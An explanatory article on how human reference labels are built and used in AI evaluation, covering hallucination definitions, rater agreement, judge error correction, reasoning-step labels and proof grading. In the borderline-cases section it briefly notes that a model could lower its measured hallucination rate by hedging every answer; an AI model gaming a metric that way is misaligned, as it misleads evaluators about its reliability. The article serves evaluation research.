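# Human reference labels for hallucination, reasoning quality and other qualitative criteria in AI evaluation

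## What reference labels are and what they are used for

Researchers who evaluate AI systems often want to measure qualities that only a reader can judge, such as whether an answer contains invented facts or whether an argument holds together. They ask people to read a sample of the system's output and mark each piece, then treat those marks as correct when calculating a score. Papers call the marks "ground truth", "gold labels" or "human consensus". "Reference label" is a more modest term because it doesn't imply that the marks are true.

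*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions for marking hallucinations, the field's word for false or fabricated content in fluent text. In one example, a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and answers "Paris, founded in 1887." The city is right, but the date is wrong by about two thousand years. One person might see that the answer names the right city and mark it as free of hallucination, while another might look up the date and mark it as a hallucination.

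The question and its answer together form an item, the thing to be labelled. In other evaluations an item may be a single claim, a stretch of text or one step of a chain of reasoning. The two people are raters, and they differ because each has a different criterion in mind for the label, meaning the property it should record. The first rater took the criterion to be "names the right capital" and the second "contains no false claim". Under Valjakka and colleagues' instructions, one specific, checkable detail that is false makes the whole answer a hallucination, even if the core of it is correct. The second rater is therefore right, and "hallucination" becomes the reference label, the human judgement that evaluators treat as correct. Evaluators can also give the same item to an automated judge, a language model with written instructions for labelling the output of AI systems, and see whether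 its label matches.

### Why these criteria need human labels

Some items need no human rater. A program can check that 4 + 7 = 11 or grade a multiple-choice test against an answer key. The Paris item also has a key, the single word "Paris", but the key is not enough to grade the answer. A program that searches for that word will pass the answer despite its false addition. A stricter program that rejects anything missing from the key will fail that answer, but it will also fail "Paris, the capital of France", which is true. Telling the true addition from the false one requires knowledge of the world. Valjakka and colleagues' raters started from the key and used Wikipedia and general web searches to check claims it left open.

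Other criteria depend on how a model states its claim. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task in which teams compete to detect hallucinations, the raters' protocol counts a fabricated claim presented as fact as a hallucination, but a wrong answer that the model hedges as only an error. A list of correct answers is not enough to make this distinction, or to judge whether one step of an argument follows from the step before.

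Capable language models can attempt all of these judgements, and evaluators increasingly use them for this. Evaluators then need labels from another source to check how often the models judge correctly.

### The three uses

The most direct use of reference labels is to score a system. For *Halluscoring 2026*, two raters labelled the responses of 17 language models against verified answers and supporting evidence. The share of a model's answers labelled "hallucination" can then serve as its score. Valjakka and colleagues had a rater label 300 answers from each of three small open-weight models. The rater found hallucinations in 51.0% of Mistral-7B's answers, 44.7% of Llama-3-8B's and 38.0% of Gemma-2-9B's. Scoring this way takes a lot of work, because a person has to read every answer from each new model.

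When people cannot label every response, evaluators have an automated judge label most of them and use reference labels to check the judge. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, used two automated judges to label all 21,600 model responses. Three human raters labelled a sample of 1,000 with the same decision rubric. Excluding three failed generations left 997 responses, and the raters' majority label served as the reference. One of the judges, GPT-5.5, agreed with it on 90.8% of them. Confidence in the judge's other labels rests on this sample, which is less than 5% of the responses. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a benchmark for gender bias, uses the same approach on a smaller scale, with four raters and 100 narratives.

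Evaluators can also use reference labels to correct a judge's scores, which gives them a new figure for the system under evaluation as well as information about the judge. If a judge flags too many answers, the share it reports for a system will be too high. Using a sample with both human and automated labels, evaluators can estimate the excess and remove it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this.

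### Reference labels and the truth

Evaluators also need a rule for turning the Paris item's two labels into one reference label. Valjakka and colleagues used their primary rater's labels for all 900 items and a second rater only to estimate how consistent the labelling was. *SciIntBench* used the majority label. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), which is about refining scientific hypotheses, an error counts as present only when both raters flag it independently. Under that last rule, the Paris answer would pass despite its false date, because only one of the two raters objected to it. Under the primary-rater rule, the outcome would depend on which of the two was the primary rater.

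Medicine has dealt with imperfect reference standards for much longer than AI evaluation has. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, defines a reference standard in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the "best available method" for establishing whether a patient has a condition. Professional opinion and practice determine which method that is. Where the standard combines several methods, the rule for combining them is part of the standard. The FDA also allows that a reference standard may be wrong for a non-negligible share of patients. All of this applies to human labels too. They may be the best available way to find out whether an answer contains a false detail, and calculations use them in place of the truth, but they can be wrong. Valjakka and colleagues describe their own labels as not error-free. *All that Glitters*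 (Hardy, 2025), a study of expert ratings of school mathematics lessons, goes further and says that labels produced by people always contain an unknown amount of error, which the usual measures of label quality can fail to show.

Those measures mostly concern reliability, which is how consistently raters assign the same labels to the same items. Validity is how well the labels record the criterion they are meant to record. For example, two raters working separately are asked to label hallucinations in ten answers to questions about capital cities. All ten answers name the right city, but three add a false founding date. Both raters check only the city and mark all ten answers as free of hallucination. Their agreement is perfect, but three of the labels are wrong because the raters measured whether the city was right instead of whether the answer contained a hallucination.

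Clearer instructions would probably fix that case, but they would not help two raters who do check the dates but rely on the same mistaken web page, which is an example of shared error. Comparing the two sets of labels reveals no problem in either case.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two raters give opposite yes-or-no labels to an item that has a definite answer, one of them must be wrong. The two raters in the study by Valjakka and colleagues differed on 29 of the 300 items that both had labelled, so at least 29 of their 600 labels were wrong. There may be more errors among the other 271 items, because the count of agreements doesn't show whether both raters were right or both were wrong. The FDA likewise notes that two diagnostic tests can agree and both be wrong. In school testing, *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*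 (2020), from the American educational-assessment organisation NCIEA, concludes that agreement statistics cannot establish how much rater inaccuracy there is, or of what type. Labels still cannot be trusted without reliability, because raters who contradict one another cannot all be recording the criterion, but reliability alone is only weak support for trusting them.

The problem carries over to automated judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that researchers have mainly defended such judges by showing that their scores correlate with human judgements, which may not be valid themselves. In the example, an automated judge that ignored founding dates would agree perfectly with the two raters.

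### Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity

Once a set of items has both reference labels and a judge's labels, a two-by-two table can fully describe the judge's errors. The table here is derived from figures that Valjakka and colleagues report for GPT-5-mini, which judged 300 answers by Llama-3-8B and was instructed to look for factual errors.

| | Reference label: hallucination | Reference label: no hallucination | Total |
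|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| Judge: no hallucination | 21 | 151 | 172 |
| Total | 134 | 166 | 300 |

Prevalence is the share of items that have the property. According to the reference labels, 134 of the 300 answers contain a hallucination, so prevalence is 44.7%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge labels correctly. The judge flagged 113 of the 134 answers with a hallucination, so its sensitivity is 84.3%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge labels correctly. The judge passed 151 of the 166 answers without a hallucination, so its specificity is 91.0%. The same two measures apply to a human rater when there is a better standard to compare the rater with.

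Overall agreement can be high even when sensitivity is low. The judge in the table agrees with the reference labels on 264 of 300 items, or 88%. If 150 of 3,000 answers (5%) contain a hallucination, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reference on 95% of the answers but has a sensitivity of zero. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement on its own for this reason.

Strictly, the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" apply only if the right-hand columns of the table sort the items correctly. When the comparison is with something less than a reference standard, the FDA recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" for the same calculations. Evaluators of AI systems seldom make this distinction, but it affects how to read the table. The 15 and the 21 count as the judge's errors because they are disagreements with one rater's labels.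 Some of those 36 items may be the rater's mistakes, and the table doesn't show which. Even a judge more accurate than the rater would be marked wrong on items that it got right and the rater got wrong.

Prevalence also affects how far a judge's raw hallucination rate is from the true rate. In the table, the judge flags 128 answers, or 42.7%, which is close to the reference figure of 44.7% because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. In the imagined set of 3,000, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch about 126 of the 150 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 258 of the 2,850 sound answers. It would report a hallucination rate of 12.8% when the true rate is 5%. This judge's raw rate is too high when prevalence is below about 37% and too low when prevalence is above it.

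The correction reverses this process. The raw share consists of the true cases the judge catches plus the non-cases it wrongly flags:

raw share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the formula that Lee and colleagues adopt, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

corrected prevalence = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

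With a raw share of 0.128, a sensitivity of 0.843 and a specificity of 0.910, the corrected share is 0.038 divided by 0.753, which brings the estimate back to about 5%. The denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes hallucinations from sound answers. If the judge flags both equally often, the denominator is zero and its labels carry no information about the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

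*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI peer review, applies the correction. An automated judge classified 65,704 pairs from different reviewers as similar or not similar. On a calibration set with known labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). The researchers used these two rates to correct the share of similar pairs in the full collection. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

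Lee and colleagues assume that raters either agree or resolve their disagreements by a fixed protocol, and they treat the resulting human evaluation as ground truth. The formula therefore recovers the share that the raters would have reported if they had labelled the whole set themselves. If they would have accepted "Paris, founded in 1887", the corrected score also counts it as acceptable.

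## Defining hallucination so that raters can label it

Whether raters label an answer a hallucination depends on how their instructions define the word. Researchers use two main definitions. Under faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that a given source or reference answer doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if it contains a false claim. Many answers get the same label under both definitions, so they are easy to confuse.

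### Two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues write both definitions as formulas. In them, a stands for the answer, R for the reference answers supplied with the question, and c for a single claim in the answer. "R ⊨ c" means that the reference answers support the claim, "R ⊭ c" means that they don't support it, and "R ⊨ ¬c" means that they contradict it. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A label of 1 means hallucination.

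faithfulness label = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a): R ⊭ c, otherwise 0

factual-correctness label = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a): R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c)), otherwise 0

A claim is "verifiable" if it states a specific fact, such as a name, date or number. It is "true" if raters following the protocol judge it correct, so applying the formula doesn't require perfect knowledge.

The definitions come apart because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. With the question "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer "Paris", there are four cases:

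| Answer | What it contains | Faithfulness label | Factual-correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | The correct answer alone | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | The correct answer and a false detail | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon" | A wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, the capital of France" | The correct answer and a true detail absent from the reference | 1 | 0 |

Only the last case separates the definitions: the one-word reference doesn't support the added phrase, but the phrase is true.

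The right definition depends on the purpose. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says, so faithfulness is the natural choice. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of hallucinations in summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary stating that water is odourless would be true but unfaithful. For general questions with short reference answers, factual correctness usually makes more sense, because a reference answer such as "Paris" isn't meant to include every true thing a model might add.

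Valjakka and colleagues' second formula, however, counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination, so it doesn't quite measure truth and would also penalise the odourless water example. If a reference answer is wrong, the formula labels a correct answer as a hallucination. Evaluators who use it therefore need to check their reference answers first.

### What the choice does to the labels

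Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers show how much the definition matters. They came from putting 300 questions to each of three models. About a third were trivia questions, a third required combining several facts, and a third invited a common misconception. Two raters labelled the answers for factual correctness, and on the 300 answers they both labelled, their kappa was 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

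Seven automated judges then labelled all 900 answers under different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and barred the use of outside knowledge. Another used the factual-correctness definition and included a warning that "absent from the reference" doesn't mean "contradicted by the reference". The table compares four judges with the primary rater on Mistral-7B's 300 answers. The rater had labelled 153 of these as hallucinations and 147 as sound.

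| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Wrongly flagged / missed | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | Wrongly flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the rater had passed. Its agreement with the rater was barely above chance. The rater was applying a different definition from the one in the prompt, so the low agreement doesn't make GPT-5.4 a bad judge. It may have applied the prompt's definition quite accurately.

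The factual-correctness prompt was longer and included a decision tree, so the extra guidance might have caused the improvement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each definition for GPT-5-mini. Across all 900 answers, kappa was 0.409 and 0.305 for the two faithfulness prompts, and 0.714 and 0.739 for the two factual-correctness prompts. The definition made far more difference than the format. In another test, they removed the added material from answers before the judge saw them. Under the faithfulness prompt, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that true additions caused many of the false alarms.

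Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between prompts. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the reason, but a judge that is told to apply faithfulness and still agrees well with factual-correctness labels may be following its instructions loosely. Kappa rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and answering model, and Llama-3-8B was the judge in both declines. Under the second prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers, although it had passed a six-case test of whether it could follow the rules.

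The study used only one rater's labels, three small models, and English questions with short reference answers. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text, and judges agreed less with the rater on these. GPT-5.4's kappa under the factual-correctness prompt was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on cut-off ones. Most importantly, nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness by hand. The experiment therefore shows that the two definitions produce very different labels, but not how accurately the judges applied the faithfulness definition or whether people would apply it more consistently than the factual-correctness one.

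### What to label

A definition also has to specify the unit that raters label. Suppose a model answers the question about France with "Paris. It was founded in 1887 and lies on the Seine." A rater who labels whole answers will record one hallucination in one answer, and a rater who labels sentences will record one in two sentences. A rater who labels claims will record one in three, since only the founding date is false. A rater who marks spans of text might highlight "1887", "founded in 1887" or the whole second sentence.

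Labelling whole answers is the simplest option, but it penalises long answers. Both of Valjakka and colleagues' formulas give an answer a label of 1 if it contains even one bad claim. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that an answer is labelled a hallucination rises from 5% with one claim to 40% with ten. A model that writes more will therefore look worse even if its claims are equally accurate. Labelling each sentence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one sentence can combine a false date with a true location.

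Atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, avoid the mixture, but somebody has to extract them. Valjakka and colleagues describe how Farquhar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 split generated biographies into individual claims, which the researchers then labelled true or false by hand. If the splitting lost or distorted a claim, the rater would never see it in its original form. Using smaller units also doesn't settle what counts as a hallucination. A rater who sees "Paris lies on the Seine" by itself still needs to know whether it matters that the reference doesn't mention it.

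Spans show where an error is, and raters can mark them without first splitting the text, but raters often disagree about where the error starts and stops. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found examples of this in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset with marked spans. In one answer, the majority label covered only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". Raters had also treated percentage signs and brackets inconsistently.

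Liu and colleagues also had 40 people correct the same 150 answers instead of marking spans. Each person used either Google or GPT-4o to help check facts, and four people rewrote each answer. Software recorded what they deleted, and the researchers treated every deleted token, a small piece of text, as part of a hallucination. When half of the raters had to agree, they identified an average of 269 tokens per answer by rewriting and 195 by marking spans. When all of them had to agree, the averages were 157 and 30. The researchers also measured agreement as the share of pairs of raters who treated a token the same way, averaged over the text and not corrected for chance. It was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for span marking.

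Rewriting probably makes people read more carefully, since they have to produce a correct version. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the span labels came from an earlier project with different raters, who could consult only Wikipedia. Up to six of them labelled each answer, and unanimity is harder to reach among six people than among four.

More deleted text doesn't necessarily mean more errors found, either. One answer in the study wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. The person correcting it replaced the film with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so the deleted sentence was true but irrelevant to the corrected answer. Rewriting is a good way to find passages that need attention, but a rater should still check which of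 the deleted claims were false.

Labels for small units are easy to convert into labels for larger ones. Bao and colleagues had raters label spans, then gave each summary the worst label that any of its spans had received. Converting summary labels into span labels requires rereading the text, which is a reason to collect finer labels when the budget allows.

### Borderline cases

Raters who agree on the definition and the unit will still meet answers that don't clearly fit either label, such as hedged errors. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers, "I'm not sure, but perhaps Lyon." Under the hedging rule in *Halluscoring 2026*, this is an error but not a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues' protocol counts it as a hallucination because it contradicts the reference, even though it is hedged. Their raters pass "I am not sure" on its own because it makes no claim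 about the capital.

The two raters applied the first rule consistently, with kappas between 0.94 and 0.977 across the 17 models. But a model could lower its hallucination rate under this rule by hedging everything. *Halluscoring 2026* combined these labels with a second dataset for its detection task, and the second dataset's published guideline has no exemption for hedging. Two similar answers could therefore have opposite labels in the same training set.

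Harmless additions raise a different problem because readers often welcome them. *FaithBench* (Bao et al.) introduced two categories between "consistent" and "unwanted". "Benign" covers additions that are clearly hallucinations under the faithfulness definition but that readers find acceptable because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them. "Questionable" covers cases that people may classify differently. The benign category corresponds to the fourth case in the Paris table. Keeping it separate lets evaluators include these additions only when they care about faithfulness.

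Counting questionable and benign cases as hallucinations can reverse a ranking. Among the 2024 models in Bao and colleagues' benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced unwanted hallucinations in 49.2% of its summaries and Phi-3-mini in 63.9%. With questionable and benign cases included, Phi-3-mini had the lower rate, at 78.7% compared with 83.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates don't represent the models' ordinary output; they are high partly because the benchmark uses summaries on which automated detectors disagreed.

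The extra categories lower agreement. Most of the 11 raters were specialists in hallucination detection, and their agreement on the consistent and unwanted classes was 0.748 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. It fell to 0.58 when the researchers treated questionable cases as a separate class and grouped benign with consistent. Discussion among the raters had raised both figures. In the first round, when they worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. The "questionable" label is useful for recording doubt, but different raters won't necessarily doubt the same items.

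Some claims are specific enough to check, but raters can find no evidence for or against them. An answer might say, for example, that Paris had 412 bakers in 1790. The guideline for the second dataset in *Halluscoring 2026* counts unsupported claims as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues' protocol is less clear. Under its step-by-step instructions, raters flag claims that they find to be false, so they wouldn't flag the claim about bakers. Read literally, however, the formula flags any specific claim that raters haven't judged correct, including this one. Raters need one rule for such claims, which may be rare in answers about capital cities but are likely to be common in answers about obscure people or recent events.

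The last choice is whether to record how serious an error is. Otherwise, a wrong founding date and a wrong drug dose both get a label of 1. The definition can include consequences, as in a clinical study that counted missing or incorrect information only if it could lead to errors in treatment. This makes the label more useful to a hospital, but the rater must then judge both truth and harm, and raters may disagree about either. Asking about them separately is usually better. Finer distinctions are also harder to apply. In the second *Halluscoring 2026* dataset, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its detailed type.

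### How often evaluators report their definitions

Many published evaluations leave some of these choices unstated. The clinical definition comes from *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Another definition in the survey gave a score of 0 for "no stuff that is not factual".

Five of the evaluations gave no definition and 18 gave no guidelines. Only six provided examples, although examples are probably the easiest way to show a rater where a boundary lies. In 11 cases the surveyors couldn't tell what source the raters had checked the text against, so a reader can't know whether the labels measure faithfulness or factual correctness. Twenty-seven evaluations reported no agreement figure.

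Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that every definition specify three things: what raters compare the text with, whether a claim must be contradicted or merely unverifiable to count, and how finely the labels divide errors into types. They found researchers were generally vague about whether unverifiable claims count. Their counts may contain errors because one person extracted the details from each paper and nobody measured agreement, although two of the team later rechecked everything. The survey stops at 2024, so practice may have improved since.

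### A sample guideline

The following guideline is for measuring factual correctness on short factual questions with a reference answer. It keeps borderline cases separate so that evaluators can change what they count without having the answers relabeled.

1. Read the question and the reference answer. If you think the reference answer is wrong, report the item and don't label it.
2. List each claim that the answer makes. If the answer breaks off, list only the complete claims.
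3. Label a claim "supported" if the reference answer supports it. If the reference answer doesn't settle it, search for evidence and save the page you relied on. You may use an AI tool to find a page, but base your label on the page itself.
4. Label the remaining claims "true addition", "false" or "can't verify". Never label a claim "false" only because the reference answer doesn't mention it.
5. For each false claim, record whether it is the main answer or a detail, and whether the model hedged it.
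6. Label the whole answer a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Don't count claims that you can't verify, but keep them on the list.

The examples below go with the question "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer "Paris".

| Answer | Claim labels | Answer label |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris, on the Seine." | Supported; true addition | No hallucination |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Supported; false (detail) | Hallucination |
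| "I'm not sure, but perhaps Lyon." | False (main answer, hedged) | Hallucination |
| "I am not sure." | No claims | No hallucination |
| "Paris, which had 412 bakers in 1790." | Supported; can't verify | No hallucination |

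## Labelling the quality of reasoning

When a model presents an argument, raters have to judge whether each claim is true and how the claims fit together. The following is an invented solution to the question "A square has a perimeter of 16 cm. What is its area?"

1. The four sides are equal, so each side is 16 ÷ 4 = 4 cm long.
2. Because the square has four equal sides, its area is four times the length of one side.
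3. The area is therefore 4 × 4 = 16 cm².
4. By the same rule, a square with sides of 5 cm has an area of 20 cm².

The final answer of 16 cm² is correct, but the rule in step 2 is wrong. The area of a square is its side multiplied by itself, which equals four times the side only when the side is 4. The square in step 4 really has an area of 25 cm². An evaluator who looks only at the final answer will mark the solution correct, even though the same reasoning would give the wrong area for almost any other square.

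### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for such cases in 237 solutions to physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, in numbered steps. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step.

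Most of these false steps mattered little. In eight solutions, the model made the mistake while trying out an idea or corrected it before reaching its conclusion. In seven, the false claim concerned something the question hadn't asked about. Another seven contained errors that happened not to affect the result, as when the same wrong factor entered a calculation twice and cancelled out. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model had to count the values in a series that lie below 14, and it wrongly argued that two of the values were identical. Those two values are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

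The share of right answers with faulty reasoning is therefore 16% if any false step counts as a fault, but about 1% if the central argument has to fail. The higher figure matters to someone who plans to reuse the model's working, and the lower one to someone who only wants to know whether the reasoning supports the answer.

Knowing the right answer doesn't necessarily help a reader find these errors. Yeadon and colleagues had eight automated judges assess the solutions with and without the correct final answer. When given the answer, the judges flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions whose final answer was wrong. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3), so there is no evidence that the answer helped. A program that only compared final answers would miss all 24, but its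 sensitivity and specificity would still average 89%, higher than for any of the eight judges without the answer.

The researchers then gave seven of the judges false answer keys. When the key matched a flawed solution's wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of these newly flagged solutions, the judges blamed a step in the middle of the argument, although the reference labels marked every step as correct. Answer keys can also be wrong by accident. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

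Nobody repeated this experiment with human raters. However, Yeadon and colleagues had the right answers at hand when they prepared their reference labels, and they acknowledge that this may have made subtle errors easier to miss, so the true number of right answers with a false step may be higher than 24.

### Types of label

Raters can record the quality of reasoning in several ways, and the table applies five of them to the solution about the square. The graded score uses a hypothetical marking scheme that gives 2 points for finding the side, 3 for stating the correct area rule and 2 for using that rule to reach 16.

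| Label | What the rater records | Label for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Whether the reasoning contains an error | Unsound |
| First false step | The earliest step that makes a false claim | Step 2 |
| Every step | Whether each step is correct | 1 correct, 2 wrong, 3 depends on the rule, 4 wrong |
| Error type | What kind of mistake each step makes | 2 draws a wrong conclusion from a true premise; 3 is right by luck; 4 repeats the mistake |
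| Graded score | Points under the marking scheme | 2 out of 7 |

A soundness label is the quickest to assign, but it doesn't record the rater's reason. Labelling the first false step also records where the argument goes wrong, and still requires only one decision. Yeadon and colleagues define the first false step as the earliest numbered step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. The step counts even if the model later corrects it or the answer doesn't depend on it. Leaving out a proof or dropping an approach doesn't count, but a false claim made along the way does.

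Their instructions include a boundary case in which a problem states that an object falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution says 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. Raters give the label to step 2. This rule means they don't have to make the harder judgement of which mistake caused the wrong answer, but it treats a mistake that doesn't affect the answer the same as one that makes it wrong. If step 2 of the square solution were correct and only step 4 were wrong, the solution would still be unsound.

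Labelling every step gives more information but needs a rule for steps that build on earlier mistakes. Step 3 of the square solution states the right area and multiplies correctly but relies on a false rule, so it will pass only if the rater checks the claim and not the support for it. Step 4 causes a similar problem because it follows logically from step 2. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only new errors in one of its experiments, so step 4 would pass.

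Error types can separate these cases. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of altered logic puzzles, sorts steps by whether the premise and the conclusion are correct. Step 1 would be "logically sound", step 2 a "deductive failure", step 3 "fortuitous correctness" and step 4 a "compounded failure". A fifth category covers sentences that draw no new conclusion. The categories are informative but not easy to apply. When GPT-4o sorted the steps, it matched the human labels 71% of the time.

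Large-scale human labelling of reasoning steps began with PRM800K (2023), a dataset of labelled steps in solutions to mathematics problems. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that followed. Some researchers now estimate step labels from a model's internal states, or by having a model complete the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Others have built benchmarks in which the task is to find the first wrong step. Repeated completion is cheaper than human labelling, but it brings back the problem of judging reasoning by its answer. Most completions from step 2 of the square solution would probably reach 16, so the false rule would get a good label.

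### Why locating an error is harder than noticing one

Yeadon and colleagues piloted their labels before the main study. The lead author prepared worked examples and a training video, and six raters then separately labelled 18 solutions to six questions. The figures below show agreement between pairs of raters.

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the reasoning contains an error | 0.859 |
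| Which step is the first false one | 0.434 |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 0.643 |

Part of the drop comes from the larger number of options. Two raters who guess "sound" or "unsound" will agree about half the time, but two who each pick one of ten steps at random will agree a tenth of the time. Counting picks within one step of each other as agreement raises that to 28%, so some of the rise from 0.434 to 0.643 is probably due to chance.

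The number of options doesn't fully explain why agreement is lower on which step is wrong than on whether there is an error. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models labelled all 237 through a structured debate. For 79.3% of the solutions labelled by both groups, the physicists and the AI models agreed on whether there was an error. Where both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. If chance agreement on the yes-or-no question is about 50%, agreement on kappa's scale is about 0.59 for that question and about 0.43 for the exact step.

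Identifying the first false step is also harder than judging whether a solution is sound. A rater who finds any error can label the solution unsound, but to name the first false step, the rater must check that every earlier step is correct. Suppose one rater knows that a 5 cm square has an area of 25 cm² and objects to step 4, while another objects to the rule in step 2. Both label the solution unsound, so the soundness label does not show that the first rater missed the original mistake.

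Even careful raters can disagree about where an error begins. A model may skip part of a derivation in one step and state a false result in the next, and Yeadon and colleagues found that neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices. Exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an idea and abandons it, caused the most disagreement in the pilot. Discussion of these cases led to the rule about false claims made along the way.

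The pilot also included labels for coherence and error type, which the researchers dropped. Raters gave the most common coherence label in 92.2% of cases, so the coherence labels hardly distinguished one solution from another. Two of the error types accounted for 74.5% of the choices.

The lead author settled disagreements in the main study without seeing which side had given which label. This adjudication set the label for 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer but a false step. Much of the evidence about those 24 therefore depends on one person's judgement, and AI models helped produce the reference labels as a whole.

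Agreement is much higher when raters only have to confirm the proposed location of an error. In Wen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 proposed which step was the first wrong one in each of 180 flawed solutions to mathematics and logic problems. A human inspector, who looked for earlier errors before deciding, agreed with 93.9% of the proposals. The problems were easier than those in Yeadon and colleagues' study, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The inspector also saw the model's choice first, which can sway a rater, so the result doesn't show that a person working alone would have found the same steps.

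### Grading proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and marking proofs only right or wrong gives an almost complete proof the same label as a blank page. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) therefore used scores from 0 to 7, as major mathematics competitions do. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience of national olympiads or competitions at the level of the Putnam, a North American university contest, scored the proofs.

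Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a marking scheme for each problem, using the problem and one or more reference solutions. The scheme listed what earned points, what lost points and what deserved no credit. An expert then scored each proof with the scheme as a guide.

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial must have a root that isn't a real number. Its scheme divides the seven points among four parts of the argument:

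- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and different, or 1 point for a partial proof

The scheme also limits a proof that stops after the second part to 3 points, and one with a flawed fourth part to 5. It deducts one point for a minor gap and gives none for naming a theorem without using it or for working through particular examples.

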